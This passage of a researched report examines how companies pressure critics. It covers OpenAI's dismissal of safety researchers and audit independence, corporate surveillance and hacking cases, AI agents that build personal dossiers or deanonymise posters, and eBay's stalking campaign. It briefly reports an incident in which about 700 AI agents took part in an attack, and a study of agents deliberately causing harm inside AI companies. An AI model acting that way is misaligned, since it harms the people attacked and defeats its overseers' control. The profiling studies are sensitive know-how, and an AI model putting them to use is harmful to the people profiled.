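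OpenAI dismissed the researchers around 1 October for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

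The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of the Astra article and say that it undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each has a separate account of what happened:

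- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was coordinating work between companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

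OpenAI could have been right about one of these three accounts and wrong about another. Wang's should be easy to check, because the IT department would have a record of her request.

Greenblatt had worked inside OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation as a METR contractor, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which makes the connection with him less damning. A message to him about that incident may have been entirely proper, while one about Astra's design could have been a serious breach. The use of disappearing messages doesn't show which it was, since many people use them out of habit. But they make it harder for an employer to check what its staff have shared, and for the staff to prove their innocence.

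OpenAI had good reason to take leaks seriously. A rival could copy a new model design, and the Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's sensitive meetings. The risk of leaks could explain why its security team asked to see personal phones, but not why the company would not give the people it dismissed its reasons in writing.

| Evidence | Would suggest an ordinary breach | Would suggest retaliation | What is public |
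|---|---|---|---|
| The messages | Secret design details that Greenblatt had no permission to see | Only public or approved material | Neither side has released them |
| The rules | A clear written rule, in force when they sent the messages | A rule that OpenAI wrote or reinterpreted afterwards | OpenAI says its policies were clear; the researchers say it was still developing some of them |
| Other staff | The same penalty for similar leaks by people who raised no concerns | Leniency for everyone except critics | No comparison |
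| The decision | Security staff followed evidence of a leak | Managers discussed the researchers' views or their contact with METR | No internal records |
| The reasons given | The same reason in public and in private | Reasons that change or conflict | Korbak's account conflicts with OpenAI's |

The messages matter most, but even a proven breach would not rule out retaliation if OpenAI searched only its critics' phones and ignored similar leaks by other staff.

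The public evidence does not settle the case. The strongest point against OpenAI is Korbak's account of what it told him. If accurate, it means OpenAI dismissed the person assigned to communicate with an auditor because of that communication. But Korbak has an interest in the dispute, and even by his description, OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint. "The way I communicated with METR" could mean that he told METR something uncomfortable, or that he sent it files he had no permission to share.

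Korbak and colleagues also warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, especially because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, but the only evidence so far is the warning itself. A better measure would be whether employees now sign fewer public statements. Before the dismissals, 394 had signed a petition about the pace of AI development.

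In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was a memo he had sent the board about poor security. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said the company told him explicitly that it would not have dismissed him without the memo. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. Two disputed cases in two and a half years are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since nobody outside the company knows how many people it has dismissed for leaks unrelated to safety.

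On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that the Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of the answer to their own questions. The label also doesn't establish that whistleblower laws protect messages like these.

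The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. As of early December, OpenAI seems not to have replied publicly, though it may have done so privately, and the researchers seem not to have sued. In an earlier letter about the Hugging Face incident, Casar had complained that OpenAI failed to provide information that members of Congress had requested. An employment lawsuit would probably reveal more than the lawmakers' letter, because discovery could compel OpenAI to produce its internal messages and the researchers to produce any of theirs that remained.

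### Auditors who need to be invited back

An outside auditor usually needs a company's permission to see unreleased models and internal messages or speak to staff. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the auditor back without giving a reason. Because the auditor is not an employee, there is no dismissal for a court to examine.

Fees add to the dependence. An audit firm with five equal clients risks a fifth of its income by offending one, and may put off the other four. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested the effect of such arrangements on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent checks found that 59% did.

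For a random selection of plants, the economists assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid. Rechecking a smoke reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

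METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it depends on them mainly for access. Its investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is a useful safeguard, though readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

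The investigation's scope probably limited it more than the redactions did. The scope excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's efforts to fix the problem. Readers may not notice these omissions as easily as they notice a redacted passage. The arrangement still did not prevent an embarrassing report. METR had access to more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

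Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had similar rights over METR's first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published version. The companies might have shared less without that right. But a company could also use it to release reassuring evidence and withhold the rest, and readers would have trouble detecting this.

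Companies can also benefit if the public overestimates how much an auditor has examined. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because that work consisted of informal pilots. An auditor that corrects such an impression may annoy the company it hopes to work with again.

In September 2026 Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. This would make them less reliant on short visits, but would presumably come with similar confidentiality duties. Korbak, Wang and Balesni fear that OpenAI will instead use their dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Auditors may learn less even if OpenAI changes no agreement. If Korbak is right about why he lost his job, the next employee assigned to help an auditor will have good reason to say as little as possible.

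## Surveillance of critics

OpenAI's security team could ask three researchers to unlock their phones because the company employed them. A company lacks this power over reporters and campaigners, so it has to use other methods, from reading newspapers to committing crimes, to learn whom they talk to and what they plan to publish.

### Where watching becomes unlawful

The legal limits differ between countries, but they usually fall in roughly these places:

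| Activity | Usually lawful | Usually unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring public statements | Reading a critic's articles and public posts | Following or contacting someone so persistently that it amounts to stalking |
| Compiling files | Listing critics' jobs and published views | In the European Union, keeping the file without a legal ground or without telling the people in it |
| Deception to obtain records | Asking openly for public records | Posing as a customer to get that person's phone or bank records |
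| Infiltration | Attending an open meeting without naming one's employer | Trespassing, recording secretly where the law requires consent, or investigating without a licence |
| Hacking | Testing the company's own systems | Entering someone else's account without permission, even with a working password |

Companies have good reasons to read what people say about them. A dairy that ignored complaints about contaminated milk would be negligent, and a press officer needs to know which reporters cover the firm. But individually harmless facts can reveal a lot when combined. If a reporter's phone records show a ten-minute call to an engineer the evening before a damaging story, the company can suspect the engineer of being the source without knowing what either of them said.

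Surveillance silences people only if they know about it or suspect it. Secret surveillance may therefore not intimidate anyone at first, but it can still expose a source, who may lose a job without learning how the company found out. It can also enable more serious harassment, as when eBay's security staff watched the home of two newsletter publishers during a stalking campaign.

### Hewlett-Packard's search for a leak

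In January 2006 the news site CNET described a private strategy meeting of directors and executives at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, citing an unnamed source. Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, had already been trying to trace earlier leaks. The company used a security firm in the Boston area, which gave work to a data broker in Florida, which used a man in Colorado called Bryan Wagner. Investigators impersonated account holders, a form of deception known as pretexting, to get phone companies to release the call records of directors, nine journalists and several others.

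Hewlett-Packard's team also posed as a disgruntled manager and emailed a CNET reporter an attachment designed to track where she forwarded it. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, admitted approving the content of the email but said he did not recall approving the tracking.

The company had a legitimate interest in investigating the leak, because directors, unlike the journalists, have a duty to keep board discussions confidential. The investigation identified a director, George Keyworth, as the source, and he left the board that September. Another director, Tom Perkins, had resigned in protest at the investigation's methods, and his complaints helped expose them.

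Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California. The state also charged Dunn and four others with crimes. Dunn said she had relied on assurances that the methods were legal, and a judge dismissed the charges against her in 2007. In a separate federal case, Wagner received three months in prison, and two men from the Florida firm received probation. Congress made it a specific federal crime to obtain phone records by pretexting.

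The company is clearly responsible for the investigation, since its chair started it. Its responsibility for the impersonation is a little less clear. Kevin Hunsaker, a company lawyer who oversaw ethics, asked a colleague how the investigators obtained phone records. The colleague said that they called phone companies under some ruse, and called the practice "on the edge". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked." Someone with authority therefore knew enough to stop the impersonation, so the company at least tolerated it.

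### TigerSwan at Standing Rock

Energy Transfer, the pipeline company that later won its case against Greenpeace, hired the security firm TigerSwan during the Dakota Access protests in 2016. A TigerSwan contractor leaked more than 100 internal documents to The Intercept, which published its first report on them in May 2017. The documents described aerial surveillance, social media monitoring and efforts to place informants among the protesters. One document called the movement "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component" and compared it to jihadist fighters.

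Energy Transfer had a real security problem. Two activists later admitted damaging the pipeline and burning construction equipment in Iowa. The company said that safety was its priority and that it communicated with the police as appropriate. Such sabotage would justify guarding equipment and watching for threats to it, but it is a poor reason to treat a whole protest movement, much of which was prayer and lawful assembly, as an insurgency.

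North Dakota's regulator for private investigators sued TigerSwan for working without a licence. TigerSwan said it had provided management consulting, which did not require one. In 2020 it agreed to pay $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement did not decide whether the infiltration was lawful, so a licensed company could conclude that the only problem was the missing licence.

The regulator had obtained about 16,000 more documents during the case. Energy Transfer argued that they were confidential, but in 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that they were public records. The evidence for Energy Transfer's role is strong because it paid TigerSwan, its contractor, for the monitoring and received regular reports. It is harder to establish whether Energy Transfer approved each attempt at infiltration.

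### Monsanto's files

In May 2019 French media revealed that a public relations firm, FleishmanHillard, had compiled a list for Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup. The list gave the contact details of more than 200 journalists, politicians, scientists and campaigners, and scored them from one to five on their influence, credibility and support for Monsanto on subjects such as pesticides.

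Bayer, the German company that had bought Monsanto the previous year, apologised and hired the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate. The lawyers found similar lists in other European countries, covering nearly 1,500 people in all, but no evidence of illegal surveillance. France's data protection regulator nevertheless fined Monsanto €400,000 in 2021, mainly because the company had not told the people on the French list that it held their data.

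The regulator said that a company may keep a list of lobbying contacts without their consent. But people cannot object to or correct a file they don't know exists. For example, a scientist whom Monsanto had scored one out of five for credibility would have had no chance to dispute the score.

In August 2019 the Guardian reported, citing documents disclosed in American court cases over the weedkiller Roundup, that Monsanto had also run an "intelligence fusion center", a term police and security agencies use for offices that pool information. Its staff monitored the journalist Carey Gillam, who had written a critical book about Roundup, and the campaign group US Right to Know. They also tracked the social media posts of the musician Neil Young, who had recorded an album attacking the company. Bayer replied that the plaintiffs' lawyers had selected the documents to give a misleading picture,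 and that Monsanto had wanted a fair and accurate discussion of its products.

The documents came from Monsanto's own files, so the company clearly decided to watch these people, but there is much less evidence that it broke the law. Reading Young's public posts was legal, as was preparing a reply to a hostile book. Still, a freelance journalist might reasonably choose another subject after learning that a company with billions in revenue had assigned staff to monitor her.

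### Dark Basin and the unnamed client

Hackers can find information in a critic's private messages that a company cannot get from public posts. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a hack-for-hire operation it named Dark Basin. Its targets included American groups behind #ExxonKnew, a campaign that accuses ExxonMobil of understanding climate change decades ago and misleading the public. Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026) notes that the hackers also targeted groups campaigning for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally.

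Citizen Lab linked the operation to BellTroX, a company in Delhi. Its director, Sumit Gupta, whom American prosecutors had charged in 2015 over another hacking scheme, denied wrongdoing. The technical evidence connecting the fake emails to BellTroX could not show who had paid for them. A company may hire a law firm or lobbyist, who may hire a private detective, who may hire a hacking firm. Each intermediary makes it easier for the company to deny asking for anything illegal.

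Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, pleaded guilty in New York to hacking-related crimes in 2022 and was sentenced the next year to six years and eight months in prison. Prosecutors said that he hired hackers to target climate campaigners, that some of the stolen documents reached the press, and that ExxonMobil's lawyers cited the resulting articles while resisting investigations by state attorneys general. Azari did not publicly name his clients.

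British police arrested a second Israeli investigator, Amit Forlit, in London in 2024 at the request of the United States. According to papers in the extradition case, his alleged clients were DCI Group, a Washington lobbying firm, and ExxonMobil, for which DCI had worked. A London judge approved the extradition in April 2025. Forlit has denied hacking, DCI called the allegations about it false, and ExxonMobil said it was neither involved in nor aware of any hacking.

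Azari's plea leaves no serious doubt that a paid contractor was involved, but it doesn't show who ultimately commissioned the work. ExxonMobil benefited if the leaks discredited the campaign, but its lawyers could have cited a newspaper article without knowing how the newspaper got its information. An extradition ruling doesn't decide whether the accused is guilty, let alone whether an alleged client was involved. On this evidence, ExxonMobil's role remains unknown.

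### Appin and its publishers

Another Indian company, Appin, shows how a firm accused of surveillance can put legal pressure on the people who describe it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that Appin had grown from a computer training business into a hack-for-hire operation with targets worldwide. Lawyers for its co-founder, Rajat Khare, denied that he had been involved in illegal hacking.

An association of Appin training centres sued Reuters in Delhi. In December 2023 a judge there ordered Reuters to take down its article about Appin while the case continued, and Reuters removed it worldwide. SentinelOne, a security company, also temporarily withdrew its technical analysis of Appin's activities. Two smaller American publishers, Techdirt and MuckRock, received demands to remove related material but refused, arguing that the Indian order did not bind them. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier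 Foundation, a digital rights group, helped them for free.

The Delhi court lifted the temporary order in October 2024, and Reuters restored the article, which had been unavailable to readers in every country for about ten months. Ignoring the order would have been much riskier for Reuters than for the small publishers that refused to comply, because Reuters had staff and a business in India.

In September 2026 two Democratic senators and a Republican congressman asked the Commerce Department to restrict sales of American technology to BellTroX, CyberRoot and Appin's successor companies. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they accuse Indian hacking groups of targeting more than 1,000 lawyers to influence lawsuits, and of pursuing cases against Google, Meta, Microsoft and The New Yorker to suppress reporting. The politicians rely on Reuters and Citizen Lab for their evidence,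 so the letter adds political weight to the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

### What a file on a critic now costs

Hewlett-Packard needed several layers of contractors to trace one leak, and Energy Transfer paid for a security force. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, have made part of this work far cheaper.

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can search online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). In tests on people who had agreed to take part, it sometimes uncovered affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. The researchers withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

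In the larger of the study's two parts, about 140 volunteers had dossiers written about them, and 89 read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, reports that the average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100. Readers rated the accuracy of their dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would have been extremely hard to discover, and 27% thought disclosure could do serious harm.

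For the other part of the study, the researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as their family, relationships and where they lived.

| | Average cost per person investigated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent, small budget | $16 | About 55% |
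| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, which makes the comparison more realistic. But they had only about four hours per person and could not interview witnesses or visit places, as a hired detective might. Seven people is also a small sample. The study is good evidence that agents can match professionals at online searches, but it provides little evidence about the rest of a detective's job.

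Nearly 97% of the volunteers who reviewed the agent's dossiers on them found at least one error, and about 3% of the statements in 20 dossiers checked in detail were false. In one case the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another it wrongly cast doubt on someone's professional achievements. An error like that could seriously harm a critic if it reached their employer in an otherwise accurate file.

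Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, ran a similar test on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors of papers at a computer science conference. Their system started with only a name and a main affiliation. The version using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, leaving six or seven errors in the average profile. Human experts found only 15 facts per person but made no mistakes.

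The paper's summary reports accuracy above 90%, a time under 10 minutes and a cost below $3. Only the version using OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved both that speed and that accuracy, and it refused to investigate 30% of the people. The Gemini version took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the human experts. Chen and colleagues chose academics because so much reliable information about them is public, so the system would probably do worse on most other people. However, the sample is a fairly close match for scientists who publish criticism under their own names.

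Lower prices matter most for people whom nobody would previously have paid to investigate. Suppose a company wants dossiers on 500 critics. Volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues estimated that a human would need a median of 30 hours to compile the dossier on them. At the investigators' hourly rate, that would cost $2,160 per dossier, or $1.08 million in total. At $100 each, the agent would cost $50,000. A large company could always afford to investigate its ten best-known critics, but now it could cheaply add the other 490. A fan of the company with some savings could also afford this, so a detailed file no longer suggests a wealthy client, and it is harder to tell who commissioned it.

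Both studies measured what agents can do with willing subjects. Neither found a company using one against its critics.

Anonymity also protects sources less than it used to. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* describes experiments in which AI agents identified people from anonymous posts on sites such as Reddit and from interview transcripts with the names removed. The method worked with tens of thousands of candidates. A reporter who quotes an unnamed employee at length may therefore reveal more about the employee's identity than the employee realises.

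### Location data from advertising

Phone apps and online advertising systems collect people's locations, and companies called data brokers sell them. The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* describes how a Belgian reporter obtained a free sample from an American broker. The sample covered two weeks in 2025 and contained about 100 million locations from a million devices. The reporter and his colleagues could identify individuals in it, and he found out where a colleague at his newspaper had been. A German journalist who covers the industry found some of his own data in a similar sample.

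Brokers usually link location records to a device's advertising ID instead of a name. This offers little protection, because a phone that is at one address at night and at a newspaper's office during the day probably belongs to a reporter who lives at that address. If an engineer's phone is in the same café as the reporter's at the same time, the data may reveal the engineer as a source, even if nobody reads their messages.

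CPJ gives one direct example of the effect on sources. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers security, met a source from a company in the business, who later realised that the company could probably work out from their phones that they had met. The source had what Poulson described as a panic attack and stopped talking to him. This is one journalist's recollection, and he did not name the company. It is still useful evidence because the source knew from the inside what the data could reveal, and stopped talking although nobody was known to have checked it.

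The documented customers for tracking tools are mostly governments. Citizen Lab found that Hungarian intelligence and police in El Salvador had used one product, Webloc. Its maker, Penlink, disputed the findings and told CPJ that its licence prohibits human rights abuses, which it said include targeting journalists. Joseph Cox, a reporter who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that the tracking data is sometimes poor and needs cleaning before use.

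Byron Tau, who wrote a book on the trade in location data, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) it was "not difficult to imagine" corporate security firms searching the data for journalists' sources. That is speculation, and CPJ documents no case of a company doing so. Such a search would be hard to detect because buying location data leaves no trace on the target's phone.

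## Smears, harassment and physical violence

Someone who knows a critic's history, habits and address can use that knowledge to discredit them, frighten them or turn up at their home. Most companies respond to criticism in milder ways, and a company can legitimately argue back even when it is wrong.

### From rebuttal to threat

A rebuttal addresses a critic's findings, and anyone who publishes findings about a large company should expect one. In January 2019, the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition. It misjudged the gender of about 31% of the darker-skinned women in their test and almost none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon replied that the researchers had tested facial analysis, not facial recognition, and had used an outdated version of the software. Dozens of AI researchers later signed a letter disputing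 Amazon's objections, and readers could check the arguments on both sides.

A smear attacks a critic's character or motives with claims that are false, misleading or irrelevant to the critic's findings. Readers reasonably want to know who paid for a report, but questions about funding become smears when they mislead. In 2018 Definers Public Affairs, a consultancy working for Facebook, gave reporters documents linking the financier George Soros to Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted to break up the company. Soros's foundation had supported some member groups but said it had not funded the campaign. Another donor, David Magerman, then said he had funded it.

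Facebook dropped Definers after the *New York Times* exposed the firm's work. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's departing head of communications, confirmed that the company had asked for research on Soros and said the documents were meant to show that the coalition was not a spontaneous grassroots movement. That may have been true, but the hint about Soros pointed reporters to the wrong donor.

Harassment is repeated, unwanted conduct aimed at the critic. It need not involve any claim about them; repeatedly sending them pizzas they didn't order, for example, can be harassment. A threat adds the prospect of violence. Since *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), American prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether the words would be taken as a threat. Police assess a threat's credibility separately, looking for things like a named target, knowledge of where the person lives,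 access to weapons and preparations already made. A critic who receives an anonymous threat usually can't check most of these, so even a threat that nobody intends to carry out can silence them.

Companies put their names to rebuttals, whereas people who send threats usually hide theirs.

### Merck's list and the pressure on John Buse

The drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug after a trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2009, lawyers for Australian patients suing the company showed a court internal Merck emails. Employees had circulated a list of doctors critical of Vioxx, with labels such as "neutralise" and "discredit". One employee wrote, "We may need to seek them out and destroy them where they live."

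The emails clearly show hostility, but they are weaker evidence of what Merck did to the doctors. "Neutralise" may have meant winning them over, since papers from American lawsuits show that Merck's marketers proposed offering some critics research or speaking work. "Discredit" is harder to interpret as harmless. James Fries, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had also complained to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that its staff had intimidated at least eight researchers. Gilmartin replied that Merck held itself to high ethical standards in its dealings with doctors.

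The Australian case was about whether Vioxx had caused a patient's heart attack. The patient won in 2010 and lost on appeal the next year. Neither result depended on how Merck had treated the doctors on its list.

The case of John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, is better documented. In 1999 he told medical meetings that Avandia, a new diabetes drug, might increase the risk of heart disease. Its maker was SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline the following year. According to a 2007 report by US Senate Finance Committee staff, based on the company's emails, executives had called Buse a "renegade", and Tachi Yamada, the head of research, had raised the possibility of suing him. Yamada also telephoned the head of Buse's department.

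Buse later recalled that GlaxoSmithKline had called him a liar and suggested he could be liable for a $4 billion fall in its market value. He asked the company to "call off the dogs" and signed a letter clarifying his views, which the company used to reassure financial analysts. The committee's staff concluded that the company had intimidated him. GlaxoSmithKline denied trying to silence Buse and said it had wanted to correct inaccurate statements about the drug.

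The company was entitled to correct Buse, and the early evidence against Avandia was thin. A 2007 analysis linked the drug to a 43% increase in the risk of heart attack, and American regulators restricted it in 2010, but they lifted most of the restrictions three years later after experts re-examined a large trial. The company could have made its case without calling Buse's boss or talking of a sum that no academic could pay. His career survived, and when the Senate report appeared he was about to become president of the American Diabetes Association.

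### eBay's campaign against two publishers

Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, have published EcommerceBytes, a newsletter for online sellers, since 1999. In 2019 members of eBay's security team terrorised them over the newsletter. The evidence is unusually firm because eBay admitted the facts in a 2024 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The agreement refers to three senior executives only by number, but eBay (2026) names the people who held their posts: Devin Wenig, the chief executive; Steve Wymer, the head of communications; and Wendy Jones, who ran global operations.

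The newsletter's coverage was not especially harsh. It reported on Wenig's pay and on a pub, modelled on a New York bar, that he had commissioned for eBay's campus. In April 2019 Wymer wrote to Wenig that "we are going to crush this lady". In May Jones told Wymer that Jim Baugh, the senior director of safety and security, had brought her some ideas and that she had told him to leave it alone. Wymer replied that she was being too kind and that Baugh should advise him instead.

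eBay had less extreme options. In June a public relations consultant suggested promoting friendlier articles, so that the newsletter would appear lower in search results, or closing the Steiners' eBay accounts for breaking its terms. The company did neither. By then, Baugh had already sent a colleague to watch the couple, and the man had scrawled the name of an anonymous eBay critic on their fence.

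On 1 August Ina Steiner published an article about eBay's lawsuit against Amazon. Thirty-three minutes later, Wenig texted Wymer: "If we are ever going to take her down ..now is the time." Wymer passed this on to Baugh and offered to manage any fallout. Six days later, Baugh asked Wymer whether neutralising the website within two weeks would suit him. Wymer replied: "I want to see ashes. As long as it takes. Whatever it takes."

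Baugh and six others carried out the campaign that month. They sent the Steiners live insects, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book about surviving the death of a spouse, and sent pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name to the neighbours. They posed on Twitter as an angry eBay seller, threatened Ina Steiner and posted the couple's address. They placed online adverts inviting strangers to the couple's home for sex. The plan was for Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on the team, to offer the Steiners help against the harassment so that they would feel grateful to eBay.

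On 15 August Baugh and two colleagues flew to Boston to fit a tracking device to the Steiners' car. The car was locked in the garage, so they failed, and the next day one of them bought tools to break in. They followed David Steiner around town until he noticed. In case the police stopped them, Baugh had told an analyst to write a false report that the Steiners had threatened eBay's staff, adding "make it up". When Natick police began to investigate, Baugh lied to them, and he and his team deleted evidence.

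All seven pleaded guilty. The table lists their sentences, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced*, and what the three senior executives later paid.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh | Senior director of safety and security | 57 months in prison |
| David Harville | Director of global resiliency | 24 months in prison |
| Philip Cooke | Security manager | 18 months in prison, then 12 months of home confinement |
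| Stephanie Popp | Senior manager of global intelligence | 12 months in prison |
| Stephanie Stockwell | Manager of global intelligence | One year of home confinement |
| Veronica Zea | Contract analyst | One year of home confinement |
| Brian Gilbert | Security manager | Time served, one year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine |
| Devin Wenig | Chief executive | No charges; $2 million to the Steiners and $1 million to charity |
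| Wendy Jones | Senior vice president | No charges; $500,000 to the Steiners |
| Steve Wymer | Head of communications | No charges; $50,000 to the Steiners |

Prosecutors charged eBay itself with six felonies, including stalking and obstruction of justice. The company paid $3 million, the legal maximum, and accepted an outside monitor for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if eBay kept to the agreement.

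The Steiners sued eBay in 2021, and a tentative settlement in February 2026 fell through. In July eBay agreed to pay them $46.15 million and give $6 million to charity, a total of about 17 times the criminal penalty. Willingham (2026), in *eBays agreed to pay nearly $50 million to couple sent cockroaches*, reports that the settlement has no confidentiality clause because the couple insisted on being free to talk about what had happened.

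eBay may not be able to pass the bill to its insurers. Simpson (2026), in *Insurer Says eBay Not Covered for $55.7M Settlement for Harassing Mass. Couple*, describes a claim by ACE, whose policy covers up to $50 million. ACE has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, partly because California bars insurance for deliberate misconduct. If ACE wins, companies will have more reason to control their security staff, since they could not count on insurance to cover a similar campaign.

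eBay's own responsibility is clear. A senior director organised the campaign using the company's staff, and eBay accepted responsibility for their acts. The evidence about the three executives is less complete. Wenig maintains that subordinates acted "in secret and without my knowledge", as Simpson (2026), in *eBay Settles Massachusetts Couple's Harassment, Stalking Claims for $55.7 Million*, reports. Fortune (2020) quoted eBay as saying that Wenig's messages were inappropriate but that it had no evidence he knew of the acts beforehand or authorised them.

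In *eBay And Former Execs Agree To Pay $56 Million*, Masnick (2026) finds the executives' denials hard to believe and objects that junior staff went to prison while their bosses lost a little money. The table shows these unequal outcomes. But Masnick attributes the phrase "whatever it takes" to Wenig, while the facts eBay admitted attribute it to Wymer, who used it in reply to a question about neutralising a website. That reply is considerably more incriminating than anything Wenig is known to have written. Yet Wymer paid the least of the three, so the size of the payments is a poor guide to who was most responsible.

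The messages show that Wenig and Wymer wanted the newsletter stopped and that Wymer promised to deal with the consequences, but not that either knew about the deliveries or the trip to Natick. Baugh told Harville he had "been ordered to find and destroy", but he had reason to exaggerate his orders when recruiting a subordinate. Executives can set off a campaign like this with vague instructions, which also make it harder to prove what they intended.

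### Killings over land and natural resources

Police traced the Steiners' stalkers to a hotel within days. People who oppose mines or logging in remote places often have no such help, and their opponents may be armed.

The campaign group Global Witness counts killings of land and environmental defenders, meaning people who protect land, natural resources or communities from harmful development. Its press release, published by allAfrica as *At Least 124 Land and Environmental Defenders Killed Globally in 2025* (2026), reports 2,375 killings and disappearances since 2012. Of the 124 killings in 2025, 105 (85%) were in Latin America. Colombia had 39 and Brazil 26, according to *Latin America accounted for 85% of environmental defender killings in 2025* (Grattan, 2026).

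| Link recorded by Global Witness | Killings in 2025 | Share of 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Land disputes | 84 | 68% |
| Mining and extraction | 11 | 9% |
| Logging | 8 | 6% |
| Agribusiness | 6 | 5% |

Linking a killing to an industry indicates what the conflict was about but does not identify the killer. The industry figures could still understate business involvement, because a rancher or timber buyer may be behind a land dispute. Global Witness suspected organised crime or hired killers in more than a third of cases.

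More than 30 organisations in over 20 countries help Global Witness find cases. Its *Documenting Killings and Disappearances of Land and Environmental Defenders* (2025) describes a year-long process of comparing data from sources such as news reports and court records. This should keep out most false reports.

Other counts are lower. Inside Climate News' *Environmental Defenders Remain Among World's Most Targeted Activists* (2026) reports that Front Line Defenders, a Dublin group that supports human rights activists, counted 84 people killed in 2025 over their work on land and the environment. The Business and Human Rights Centre's figure of 53 covers only people who had raised concerns about business. As with the lists of SLAPPs, different definitions and networks probably explain much of the gap.

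Global Witness's count of killings has fallen two years in a row, to 196 in 2023 and 142 in 2024. *146 Land and Environmental Defenders Killed or Disappeared in 2024* (Shah, 2025) reports that the group attributed the first fall to underreporting and difficulties in verifying cases. Underreporting could explain a fall only if it was worse than the year before. That could have happened if fighting or new restrictions kept local researchers away, and Global Witness says such conditions make attacks in Africa especially hard to document.

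The number of killings can also fall because earlier violence has frightened survivors into giving up, or because their opponents have turned to other methods. Global Witness recorded fewer killings in Asia than in Latin America, but it describes widespread criminal accusations in Asia, often circulated through smear campaigns on social media. In Indonesia, Indigenous Dayak people who opposed a pulpwood producer faced allegations that could lead to years in prison.

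Still, some of the decline may be real. Killings fell from 48 to 39 in Colombia and from 19 to 10 in Mexico, but more than doubled in Brazil. A campaign group has more reason to question a falling count than a rising one. Readers also cannot tell from the global total whether defenders in a particular district are safer.

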